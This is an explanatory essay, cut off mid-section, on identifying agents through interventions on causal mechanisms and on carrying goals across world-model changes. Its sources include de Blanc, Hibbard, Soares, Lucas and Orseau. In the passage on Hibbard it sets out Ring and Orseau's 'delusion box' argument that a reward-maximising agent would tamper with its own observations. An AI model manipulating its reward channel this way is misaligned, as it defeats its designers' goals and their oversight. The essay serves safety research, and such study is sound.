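# Discovering agents in a world model through interventions on mechanisms

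## World models, goals and causal graphs

One way to define an agent is as a system that would act by a different rule if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this definition and gives a procedure for finding agents by experiment. This is useful in AI safety research, where it matters which parts of a trained system pursue goals. It also bears on an older problem in the field. Designers specify a goal in the terms of one world model, and a learning system may later replace that model with a better one that lacks those terms. If agents can still be identified in the new model, the goals that concern people might carry over to it. This idea draws on world models, utility functions and causal graphs.

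### World models and the goals stated in them

A world model is the set of states, entities and rules that a reasoner uses to describe its environment and predict what will happen there. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds, which let them try out an action without performing it. AI researchers have since applied the term "world model" to very different systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

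The Shanghai team starts from a fairly standard formal framework. The environment is in some state that the reasoner cannot see directly. The reasoner acts, the state changes by a rule that depends on the old state and the action, and an observation then partly reveals the new state. A world model is the reasoner's own version of those states and rules. The team also requires a useful model to predict how the environment changes when someone intervenes in it, as well as which observations tend to occur together. A video generator can produce realistic footage without meeting this requirement.

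A utility function assigns a number U(s) to each state s of the model, with higher numbers for better states. To compare actions, the agent multiplies the utility of each state in the model by the probability that the action leads to it, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the largest total.

A utility function over the model can be written for chess because the designer knows the whole environment in advance. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, put chess at one end of a range. At the other end he put an environment about which the designer knows nothing, and for which nobody can write such a function. The physical world lies in between. A designer knows that it contains people, buildings and debts, but the agent has to learn its own model. So the utility function must begin as a set of descriptions (text, images, tables of numbers) for the agent to match to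 structures in the model it learns. If the descriptions match nothing, Hibbard wrote, the agent fails or keeps searching.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered the same gap for an agent that already has a working model and a working goal, and then replaces the model. He called the model an ontology. Replacing one ontology with another is an ontology shift, and the problem this creates for the agent's goal is an ontological crisis.

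De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to write down because temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. The function U takes states described in atoms as input, and the new model has no such states. U is therefore undefined, rather than low or zero, and the agent cannot compute the sum it uses to compare actions. De Blanc concluded that the agent must resolve this crisis before it can plan, and he proposed a method that carries the goal across by matching the predictions of the two models.

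This is a real problem for a program that has only the function U. Physicists went on using thermometers after quantum mechanics arrived, but the program cannot use whatever method allowed them to do so. De Blanc granted that people go through ontological crises too, but he left open how they resolve them.

A more serious solution is to state the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same whichever model the agent adopts. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate.

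Hibbard recounts a quantitative version of this objection by Ring and Orseau. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose the reward is at most 1 and honest work brings 0.8 on average. An agent that thinks the box exists with probability P can expect at least P from trying to use it, and at most 0.8P + (1 − P) from leaving it alone. Once P passes 5/6, the agent expects more reward from trying the box. Hibbard's remedy was to compute utility from the agent's model, and he thought his own motives worked that way. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy without observing them. The drawback, as already described, is that a goal that refers to a model is exposed to changes in the model.

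### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives a more exact way to state the requirement that a world model cover interventions. It has a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. The matching causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

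Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use a garden with a sprinkler. With rain as a variable in its own right, the garden has three equations:

- Rain: R = 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise R = 0.
- Sprinkler: S = 1 − R, so it runs exactly when there is no rain.
- Grass: G = 1 (green) if R = 1 or S = 1, and otherwise G = 0.

The graph has arrows from R to S, from R to G and from S to G. All the randomness sits in the rain.

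The observational distribution gives the probabilities of what a bystander would see. In this example, it rains and the sprinkler is off on 30% of days, and it is dry and the sprinkler is on for the other 70%. The grass is green every day. The sprinkler is off only when it rains, so a bystander who sees it off can be certain that the grass is green, which is written P(G = 1 | S = 0) = 1.

Suppose instead that someone turns the sprinkler off by hand. Judea Pearl, whose work this approach builds on, writes this act as do(S = 0). To compute its effect, we replace the sprinkler's equation with S = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. Rain still comes with probability 0.3, and the grass now depends on rain alone, so P(G = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.3. This is an interventional distribution. If we had only observed that the sprinkler was off, the probability would be P(G = 1 | S = 0) = 1.

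That 0.3 does not appear in any record of the undisturbed garden. If plastic turf replaced the lawn, so that G = 1 whatever the weather, a bystander would record exactly the same data, but do(S = 0) would now leave the "grass" green with certainty. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* explains the general problem. The same joint probabilities can be factorised with S as a cause of G or with G as a cause of S, so without the graph we can't tell which factor an intervention should replace.

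More observations alone do not show what causes what. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, mention that the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. A bigger sample of students would only confirm the pattern. To find out whether struggling students should study less, a researcher needs either expert knowledge about which causal explanations are plausible or data from interventions or natural events that resemble them.

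Turning the sprinkler off by hand is a hard intervention because it fixes the variable's value. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes, so its value can still vary. Suppose the valve starts to stick, and the sprinkler fails to run on half of the dry days. It still never runs in the rain, so its state still depends on the weather, but by a different rule. The grass is now green with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) treats a hard intervention as a special case of a soft one, in which the new rule returns the same value whatever the causes do.

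### Mechanisms and decision rules

A variable's mechanism is the rule by which it gets its value from its causes. In the garden, each mechanism is separate from the others, so a sticking valve doesn't change how grass responds to water. The usual definition of an intervention relies on this separation. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states it, fixing some variables leaves the mechanism of every other variable unchanged. This describes the garden well, but it describes a market poorly if the change lasts and the sellers learn of it, because they may then change how they make decisions.

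Kenton and colleagues open with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the example. The firm pays a cost c for each unit, learns that cost every morning, and then sets a price p. Customers buy 100 − bp units (or none, if that is negative), where b measures how sensitive they are to price. Profit is (p − c)(100 − bp), and setting its derivative to zero gives the best price, p = 50/b + c/2. As long as b = 1, the firm follows the rule p = 50 + c/2, so it charges 60 when the cost is 20 and 65 when the cost is 30. A mechanism like this, which maps what a decision-maker observes to what it does, is called a decision rule.

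Now b rises to 2, and the firm finds out. Its best rule becomes p = 25 + c/2. At a cost of 20, it charges 35 and sells 30 units. At the old price of 60, it would have sold none. The firm changed its rule because its customers now respond differently to prices, even though its cost stayed the same.

This differs from the firm's ordinary response to a higher cost. When the cost rises from 20 to 30, the firm raises its price by 5 under the same rule. A till programmed with the fixed formula p = 50 + c/2 would do the same. As long as b stays at 1, the till and the firm charge the same price at every cost, so nobody could tell them apart from sales records, however long. After b changes, the till still charges 60. Kenton and colleagues make the same contrast with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops water as well as anything an engineer might have put there,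 but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

A causal graph can show this dependence if the mechanisms have their own nodes. Price and sales are object-level variables, which stand for things that happen. Each has a matching mechanism variable, written with a tilde, whose value is a rule. For the price P, the value of P̃ might be "charge 50 + c/2". For the quantity sold, the value of Q̃ is the way customers respond to the price. An arrow from Q̃ to P̃ means that the firm's decision rule depends on how its customers respond. Hammond and colleagues added such arrows to diagrams of games because the older diagrams didn't show how players arrive at their policies. A diagram that includes these arrows is called a mechanised causal graph.

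Whether the firm adapts its decision rule to a change depends on when the change happens and whether the firm knows about it. If a snowstorm keeps everyone at home one Tuesday, after the firm has set its prices, the firm loses a day's sales but keeps its decision rule. The storm is an object-level intervention. A lasting rise in customers' price-sensitivity, which the firm can discover and respond to, is a mechanism intervention. Kenton and colleagues suggest picturing many repeated rounds. A mechanism intervention holds in every round, so the decision-maker can adapt to it from experience, while an object-level intervention occurs in a single round, after behaviour has settled. A firm that never learned of the change in its customers would keep its old rule, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the firm, like the till, is not an agent.

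In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make the same point using the garden example, but with a Mr Jones controlling the sprinkler. If someone plants a type of grass that needs less water, Mr Jones may change his watering habits, while the automatic sprinkler in the three equations above would run as before.

One question is whether changes of this kind can distinguish agents from other things in general, including in systems where nobody knows beforehand which variables are decisions or what those decisions are for. The answer looks easy for the firm only because everyone already knew that the firm was the agent.

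The other question is whether a reasoner that changes world models would keep its values about people intact if it kept decision rules distinct from all other mechanisms. Hibbard expected utility functions to refer to structures that include people, with their health, wealth and happiness, and a description of a person can fail to match a new model, just as the earlier agent's description of atoms did. Some values about people also seem to concern how they decide, not only what happens to them. For example, whether a signature on a form amounts to consent depends, at least in part, on whether the signer would have refused worse terms, which is a fact about the signer's decision rule. A new world model might predict every signature correctly and contain nothing that corresponds to the signer's way of deciding. One reason to doubt that keeping decision rules distinct would be enough is that,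 as Kenton and colleagues note, which variables count as decisions depends on which variables the modeller has included, and an ontology shift changes those variables.

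## 2011: carrying a goal into a new world model by matching predictions

De Blanc's method carries a goal into a new model by comparing the old and new models as wholes, without the descriptions that Hibbard relied on. If a state in the new model leads to the same things as some state in the old one, the new state should get the old state's value.

### The map between two models

De Blanc worked with finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. The next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, while the sensor reading depends only on the state. Both can involve chance.

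Matrices specify such a model completely. With n states, each action x has an n × n transition matrix T(x). Column j of T(x) lists the probabilities of the next state when the model is in state j and the agent does x. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Both models have the same actions and readings, because de Blanc treated these as fixed properties of the agent's body.

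The goal is a utility function U on the old states. To value a new state, the agent has to know which old state it corresponds to, and there may be no clean answer. So de Blanc looked for a stochastic map φ, which assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over the old states o. The translated utility is U composed with φ:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o), summed over all old states o.

If φ divides a new state equally between an old state worth 10 and an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 5.

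Any φ yields some utility function, so the hard part is choosing one. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic (one is a relabelled copy of the other), φ should be the relabelling. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism. He expected near-isomorphism to be common because both models describe the same reality. That expectation seems safer for small corrections than for the move from atoms to quantum mechanics, his own opening example.

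To measure how well φ works, he added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. The old model predicts what action x does in a new state by translating the state with φ, applying T₀(x), and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to that of T₁(x). The readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same must hold with the models swapped.

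De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). This is zero when the approximation q equals the true distribution p, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

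The sum above has A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹ where the paper's formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. The paper's version looks like a mistake, because in its worked example φ⁻¹ is a 5 × 4 matrix and A₀ is 3 × 4, so the product φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined. The sum above follows de Blanc's prose, which compares A₀φ with A₁.

### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). The old model's matrices are:

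```
T0(left)     T0(right)    A0
1 1 0 0      0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0      1 0 0 0      0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1      0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0      0 0 1 1
```

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells:

```
T1(left)       T1(right)      A1
1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1      0 0 1 0 0
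0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1
```

Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc conceded that stopping one cell short might be barely defensible, since the corridor is longer than expected.

No pair of maps can make these models agree perfectly, since it takes three steps to cross one corridor and four to cross the other. De Blanc used hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that reduce the sum. From random starting points, his program found several local optima. The best result of ten runs was:

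```
φ (new to old)             φ⁻¹ (old to new)
1  0  0      0  0          1  0.014  0.001  0
0  1  0.503  0  0          0  0.715  0      0
0  0  0.496  1  0          0  0.270  0.283  0
0  0  0      0  1          0  0      0.715  0
                           0  0      0      1
```

Each column of φ stands for a new cell. The two cells at each end of the new corridor match the two at the same end of the old one, and the middle cell splits about equally between old cells 2 and 3. Multiplying U by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end.

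The simulation is fairly rough. For example, a step left from new cell 4 should lead to new cell 3 with certainty. φ sends new cell 4 to old cell 3, the step leads to old cell 2, and φ⁻¹ then gives new cell 2 a probability of 0.715 and the correct cell, 3, only 0.270. That one column adds −ln 0.270, or about 1.31, to the sum.

De Blanc observed that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to identity matrices, so translating there and back loses little information. This slightly overstates how close φ⁻¹φ is to the identity, since an agent that starts in the middle of the five cells has only a 0.276 probability of still being there after the round trip.

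The example is also easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Only the right-hand cell produces the reading "right end" in either model, so the output term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is enough to match those two cells. A goal defined in terms of sensor readings would have carried over to the new model just as well.

De Blanc did not test a goal that the sensors cannot identify, but we can calculate the result for one from his φ. Suppose the agent wants to stand in the third of the four cells, so U = (0, 0, 1, 0). The translated utility is (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), and the agent heads for new cell 4. "One step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" described the same cell in the old corridor, but in the new one they describe cells 4 and 3 respectively. The method gives cell 4 the higher utility, although the original goal contained no reason to prefer either description.

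### When the new model merges states

In the corridor example, the new model has more states than the old one. A more serious problem arises if the new model merges states that the agent valued differently.

Let g(o) be the new state that replaces old state o. The old values carry over exactly if some function V on the new states satisfies V(g(o)) = U(o) for every o. Suppose g sends both a and b to the same new state m. V assigns m a single number, so this works only if U(a) = U(b). Conversely, if U is equal across every group of merged states, V can simply take the shared value. So a goal survives a merger exactly when it never distinguished between the states that merged. If it did, and φ gives a probability p and b probability 1 − p, the best the translation can do is an average:

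U′(m) = pU(a) + (1 − p)U(b).

This limit does not depend on how de Blanc chooses φ. For example, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear map that recovers the old features of every trajectory from its new features. No such map exists if two trajectories have different old features but identical new ones.

An agent might value an original painting at 10 and a perfect copy at 2, even though none of its sensors can tell them apart and none of its actions turns one into the other. A new model that tracks only the pigment has one state for both, and it predicts the agent's readings as well as the old model did. The value of this merged state is the average of 10 and 2, weighted by the probability p that the state is mapped to the original. De Blanc's sum doesn't include how often such paintings are originals. The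 only terms that involve p come from using the new model to simulate the old one. Each action that leaves the painting in place adds −log p for the original and −log(1 − p) for the copy, and their total is smallest at p = ½. The merged state is therefore worth 6, even if nearly every painting is genuine, and an agent that owns the original would now swap it for something worth 7, although it used to value the original at 10.

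Mergers like this are expected from any learner that keeps only what helps it predict. Work from 2025 on natural latents and minimal predictive states examines which concepts are guaranteed to translate between such models.

### A person and a device with the same transitions

De Blanc's comparison uses more than passive observation. T(x) gives the result of doing x, so the agent is like someone who can turn the sprinkler off by hand and see what happens to the grass. But only the agent's actions vary. The matrices describe a single regime, one fixed setting of the environment's mechanisms, and the sum never compares what the models predict would happen if something else in the world began to work by a different rule.

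In the earlier example, the firm and the till charge the same prices until customers' price-sensitivity changes. Suppose the agent is their supplier. It can set the cost at 20 or 30, and it then sees a price of 60 or 65. Its old model has four states: firm at 60, firm at 65, till at 60 and till at 65. The agent values dealing with the firm at 1 and with the till at 0. If we swap the firm and the till throughout the model, every matrix stays the same.

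Suppose the new model has four states with the same structure. Two maps then reduce de Blanc's sum to zero. One sends the firm to the firm, and the other sends the till to the firm. Hill-climbing could end at either, and if it ended at the second, the agent would value the till instead of the firm. This follows from the requirement that labels should not matter. If the new model has only two states, one for each price, each state is worth ½. Similarly, a signature from someone who could have refused would be interchangeable with one from someone who could not, provided the occasion to refuse never arose.

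A larger finite-state model could let the supplier tell the two apart. If its states also recorded customers' price-sensitivity, and that sometimes rose, the transition matrices would show that only the firm adjusts its prices in response. But the method doesn't require the model to include price-sensitivity, and a model can predict perfectly within one regime without it. Even in the larger model, the firm's new price would be one more transition, with nothing to mark it as a change of decision rule.

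### Later statements of the problem

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was computationally intractable for large models. Extending it would require handling new sensors and motors, continuous models and time steps of different sizes. He also questioned separating an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about the state of the world. An alternative would be a single model with utilities for only some of its states, from which the agent would generalise to the rest.

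*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the problem as still open four years later. Soares's version is harder in one respect, because the environment can be any computer program that produces the agent's observations, whereas de Blanc's agent has both models written out with their states listed. The agent's goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Counting the diamond requires first finding the atoms in the program, which Soares called ontology identification. He expected an accurate quantum model to contain something that corresponds to atoms, but with many edge cases.

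An agent may keep acting even if it fails to carry its goal into a new model. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, described a system that learns to value diamond in an atomic model and then adopts a nuclear one, with protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects. If it finds no carbon atoms there, it becomes indifferent between all outcomes in the model it now thinks is almost certainly right. Its choices then depend on the tiny probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Soares suggested that the system might reuse its method for inferring causes from sensor data to work out what its training labels referred to, and do so again whenever its model improved. He thought formalising this would require new ideas.

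Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, adds that translating a goal can settle moral questions. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. People who come to see minds as made of parts face a similar choice about chimpanzees, which have only some of the parts of a human mind. Under De Blanc's sum, such cases would depend only on how similar the transitions and readings are.

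A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the diamond example creates much of the difficulty, because it encourages designers to point at an object in a hand-written model. The commenter argued that a system that first learned what a "programmer" is from its perceptions could learn it again the same way under new physics. This is a good reply when perceptions are enough to determine the meaning, but they would not be enough for the supplier, who gets the same readings from the firm and the till.

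In humans, the problem mostly concerns how we model people. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) starts with a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics. Wei Dai argued that everyday human models treat Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic kinds of thing, with pain as something like a tag attached to a person. Selfishness is simple in such a model because it only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently. An AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

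On this account, people mostly avoid the crisis by keeping their old model and consulting physics for particular predictions, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles make up a person. Wei Dai doubted that this would still work in a future with vast numbers of copies of one person, or group minds without clear boundaries between individuals, and suspected that no principled translation might exist. One commenter thought it more likely that there would be too many translations, since a great many would keep the robot collecting change in its original house.

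## Before 2022: recognising agents by purpose, by compression and by assumption

De Blanc's maps could swap the firm and the till because nothing in the matrices identified either one as an agent. Researchers had been looking for ways to identify agents since at least the 1940s, first in engineering and later in philosophy, economics and machine learning.

### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying machines and animals in the same way, by relating an object's inputs to its outputs and ignoring how it is built. The essay helped found cybernetics. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived.

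Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though its designer had a purpose, because its hands move towards no final condition. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, because signals from the target correct its course. This correction is an example of negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the output and so reduces the error.

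In an invented example of feedback, the torpedo's error e is the angle between its heading and its target. Every second the torpedo turns its rudder by k × e, and each unit of rudder changes the heading by g, so the next error is (1 − kg)e. With k = 0.5 and g = 1, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4 and then to 2. If k is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots and the error goes from 8 to −12 to 18. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

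If someone connects the rudder backwards, so that g = −1, then with k = 0.5 the error grows from 8 to 12 to 18, and the torpedo turns away from its target. A helmsman who noticed the fault would start turning the wheel the other way, but the torpedo has only one rule and follows it whatever the rudder does. Its feedback adapts its course to the target's position, much as the till adapts its price to the cost.

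The 1943 definition does not capture this difference between torpedo and helmsman. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately set questions of causality aside, and they conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague enough to make the definition "operationally largely meaningless", although they thought the concept useful. In 2020, Flint gave a similar account, defining an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues objected that this does not specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

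The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account centres on interpretation. An observer can take the physical stance, predicting a thing's behaviour from its constitution and the laws of physics, or the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent that will act on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the choice with a falling stone. Newton's laws are the simpler explanation here, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

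Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Which description works better depends partly on the observer's knowledge and computing power, so on this view there may be no single answer to whether something is an agent. Kenton and colleagues used another of Dennett's ideas, that an agent's outputs are "moved by reasons" and so should change when the reasons do.

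### Decision rules that change with policy

Economists had already worked out the consequences of this for people they assumed to be rational. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the practice of fitting equations to past data and using them to compare government policies, because the equations summarise people's decision rules, and the best rule depends on the policy people expect.

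His best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, an apparent trade-off in which higher inflation brings higher output or lower unemployment. Each seller sees the price in its own market but cannot tell how much of a rise is general inflation and how much is local demand. Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected, and τ² the variance of local prices around the general level. The seller's best guess attributes a share θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise to local demand. If sellers raise output by β per cent for each per cent of apparent local increase, then total output, measured as a percentage above normal, is

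y = θβ(inflation − π),

where π is the inflation that sellers expect.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ = ½, β = 1 and π = 2. An economist who watches inflation fluctuate around 2% will find that the line y = ½ × inflation − 1 fits well. The line predicts that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. But if the government adopts 6% as its policy and sellers come to expect it, the line becomes y = ½ × inflation − 3, and average output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes the price level more erratic, so that σ² rises from τ² to 3τ², θ falls to ¼ and the slope halves. More data from the earlier period would have made the economist's estimate of the original line more precise, but would not have improved the forecast of output under the new policy.

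In another of Lucas's examples, the effect of a tax credit depends on what people think the rule is. Some economists had estimated how a credit would affect investment, assuming that firms would regard it as permanent. In Lucas's rough calculation, a credit that came and went frequently would have about seven times that effect when switched on, because firms would hurry to invest while it lasted.

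Lucas also saw signs of changing decision rules in the way forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. He suspected that the equations drifted partly because people were adapting. This drift did little harm to forecasts a few months ahead, but he thought it made the equations useless for comparing policies. He allowed that economists could still predict how people would respond to a policy rule that the public understood.

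Lucas assumed that people optimise and concluded that their rules would shift with policy. The 2022 test for agents roughly reverses this inference, treating a shift in a rule as evidence of an agent. The reversed inference needs more care because rules can shift for other reasons. As Lucas noted, some equations drift because technology changes, and an invention can change how a production process responds without the process being an agent.

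### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into rival statistical hypotheses. A device is a rule that maps a history of inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly chooses actions that serve it. The observer computes how probable the recorded behaviour is under each hypothesis. M_d is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the candidate devices give to the record, and M_g is the same for all the candidate agents. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

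P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To compute M_g, the observer needs a model of the environment. For each goal, it works out the best actions at every step and assumes the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. It then averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so that a system can make mistakes and still count as an agent.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, each with its own probabilities for the next move. An agent's goal was to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better explanation.

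| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning when blocked | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (0.92) |

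For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. A simple rule about turning explains the path along the walls much better than a desire to avoid walls does. Neither hypothesis fits the random path, and "device" wins only because there is no third option.

Orseau and colleagues' method classified the path that changed direction as an agent's because their model lets agents occasionally switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14, and the path would have been classified as a device's. These results are sensible for a toy domain, but they depend on which agents and devices the observer thinks to include.

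They also concern only the path. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, and a replayed script would get the same probability as a planner that took the same route. If the balloon were somewhere else, only the planner would go there, but the record doesn't show this difference.

### A single choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues raised two objections to this approach. One is that in very simple settings there is nothing to compress. Their example of an agent is a mouse that chooses between left and right, and "go right" is already about as short as a description can be.

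The formulas in *Agents and Devices* bear this out. Suppose that a system makes the same binary choice T times, with nothing to observe, and goes right k times. A device with a single situation to respond to gives this record the probability

M_d = k!(T − k)!/(T + 1)!.

The record is exactly as probable if the mouse is an agent whose goal makes one option better than the other, whichever option that is, as it is if the mouse is not an agent. So P(agent | record) is ½ after one choice and still ½ after a thousand, even if the mouse goes right every time and always finds cheese there. The objection is therefore stronger than Kenton and colleagues made it, because repeating the choice doesn't help to tell whether the mouse is an agent.

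Their other objection is that compression depends only on what a system actually does, and a system may do the best thing by accident. Suppose that rocks come in 100 sizes and only one size blocks the pipe completely. An observer who thinks all sizes are equally likely for a device gives that size a probability of 1/100. If the observer also thinks an agent has a 1/4 chance of wanting to stop the water, and an agent with this goal would certainly pick the right size, the odds are at least 25 to 1 that a rock of that size is an agent.

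Orseau and colleagues could reasonably reply that this observer knows too little about rocks. If half of the rocks in that stream bed are the size of the pipe, M_d rises to ½. If no other goal predicts this size, the odds then fall to 1 to 2, so the rock is probably a device. But the odds would be the same for an engineer who cut a plug to fit the pipe, because the recorded size is the same.

A richer set of devices has the same drawback. P(agent | record) depends only on the record, the observer's model of the environment and the observer's priors, so two systems with the same record in the same environment get the same value, whatever the priors are. No prior over devices can therefore separate the firm from the till under steady demand, because it changes the probability for both equally. For the mouse, a prior that favoured the rule "always go right" would break the tie, but only by adding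 an assumption about which rules are common.

A thermostat and a person who works the heater by hand both turn the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. After ten cold readings and ten warm ones, the simple device mixture gives their shared record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, and the model of an agent that wants a comfortable room gives it 1/21. Each system therefore has a probability of about 0.85 of being an agent. If the observer reserves a tenth of the device weight for the rule "on when cold, off when warm", that probability drops to 0.31 for both.

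Now suppose that the heater starts to cool the room instead, and that both systems face another ten cold readings and ten warm ones. Kenton and colleagues use this change to show that an existing thermostat does not adapt. It keeps switching the heater on in the cold, and its probability of being an agent drops below one in ten billion under the original device mixture. The person realises what has happened, reverses the rule and is almost certainly an agent. The person's probability of being an agent stays above 0.99 even if the device rules may depend on whether the heater warms or cools the room. The Bayesian comparison can therefore detect adaptation when the record includes a change that calls for it, but *Agents and Devices* does not require the record to include one.

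Orseau and colleagues also considered the broadest possible prior over devices, which includes every computable rule and gives more weight to shorter programs. One of these programs is an interpreter that can run any agent as a device, so if the interpreter is c bits long, M_d is always at least M_g/2^c. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long and purposeful the behaviour. They suggested penalising devices for computing time as well, but their framework does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To counter this, they proposed penalising complicated goals more heavily. The line between agents and devices thus depends on how the observer penalises computation, which has little to do with whether the system would adapt.

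### Diagrams in which the modeller names the agent

Much safety research started from a diagram in which someone had already marked the agents, and so avoided the problem of recognising them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard version, the causal influence diagram. It is a causal graph without cycles and with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent wants to maximise, and the remaining nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. All nodes except decision nodes have equations, as in a structural causal model. A decision node gets its equation when the agent adopts a policy.

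Influence diagrams were developed much earlier to help people make decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead used them to predict what a machine-learning system would do if trained to maximise a given objective. The diagrams are appealing for this because many conclusions depend only on the arrows. A forerunner, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), had already argued that using the structure alone makes both modelling and inference easier, since nobody has to specify exact probabilities.

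One of their examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this imagined population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The analysis goes as follows:

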